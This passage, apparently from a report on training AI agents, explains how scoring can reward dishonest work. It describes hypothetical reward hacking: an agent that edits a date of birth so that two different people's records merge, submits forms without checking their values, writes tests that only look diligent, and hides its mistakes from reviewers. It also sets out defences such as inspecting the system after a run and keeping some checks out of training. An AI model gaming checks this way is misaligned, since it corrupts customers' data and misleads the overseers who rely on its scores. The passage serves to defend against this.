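Chen and colleagues' argument also applies to scoring. If two ways of working leave the same record, they earn the same score, and training gives the agent no reason to prefer the honest one. Suppose the score for a merge requires the two dates of birth to match. An agent could learn to edit one date on the staging copy and then propose the merge. The final record would show matching dates, so the agent would earn full marks even though it had merged the records of two different people.

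Saving the state after every call, as Wang, Su and colleagues did, would expose the edit, and so would comparing the dates with the original database. Verma gives a simpler example of the same weakness, in which the scoring program checks that a web form went through but not that its values are right, so the agent learns to submit forms. *VeriCUA* (2026), which trains models to verify the work of agents that operate computers, points out that a recording can omit part of the state and that the verifier may have to inspect the system itself. A staging copy makes this practical because the scoring program can keep querying it after the agent has stopped.

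Developers can also score how the agent works. *Orchard* (2026) does this for programming agents, because a reward for passing tests cannot distinguish a robust fix from a lucky one. A model reads the whole run and scores habits such as writing a test that reproduces the bug. The scorer sees more of the history this way, but the agent may still learn to write tests that make it look diligent but prove little.

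Rewarding an agent for a reviewer's approval is especially risky. If the reviewer notices 60% of wrong merges, the other 40% get the same reward as correct ones, and the agent can gain by making its mistakes harder to notice. A company that trains an agent on its own clean-ups should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing. For example, it could ask a random sample of customers whether both accounts in a merge were theirs. If the agent's scores on the training checks keep rising but the customers' answers do not improve, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the checks.
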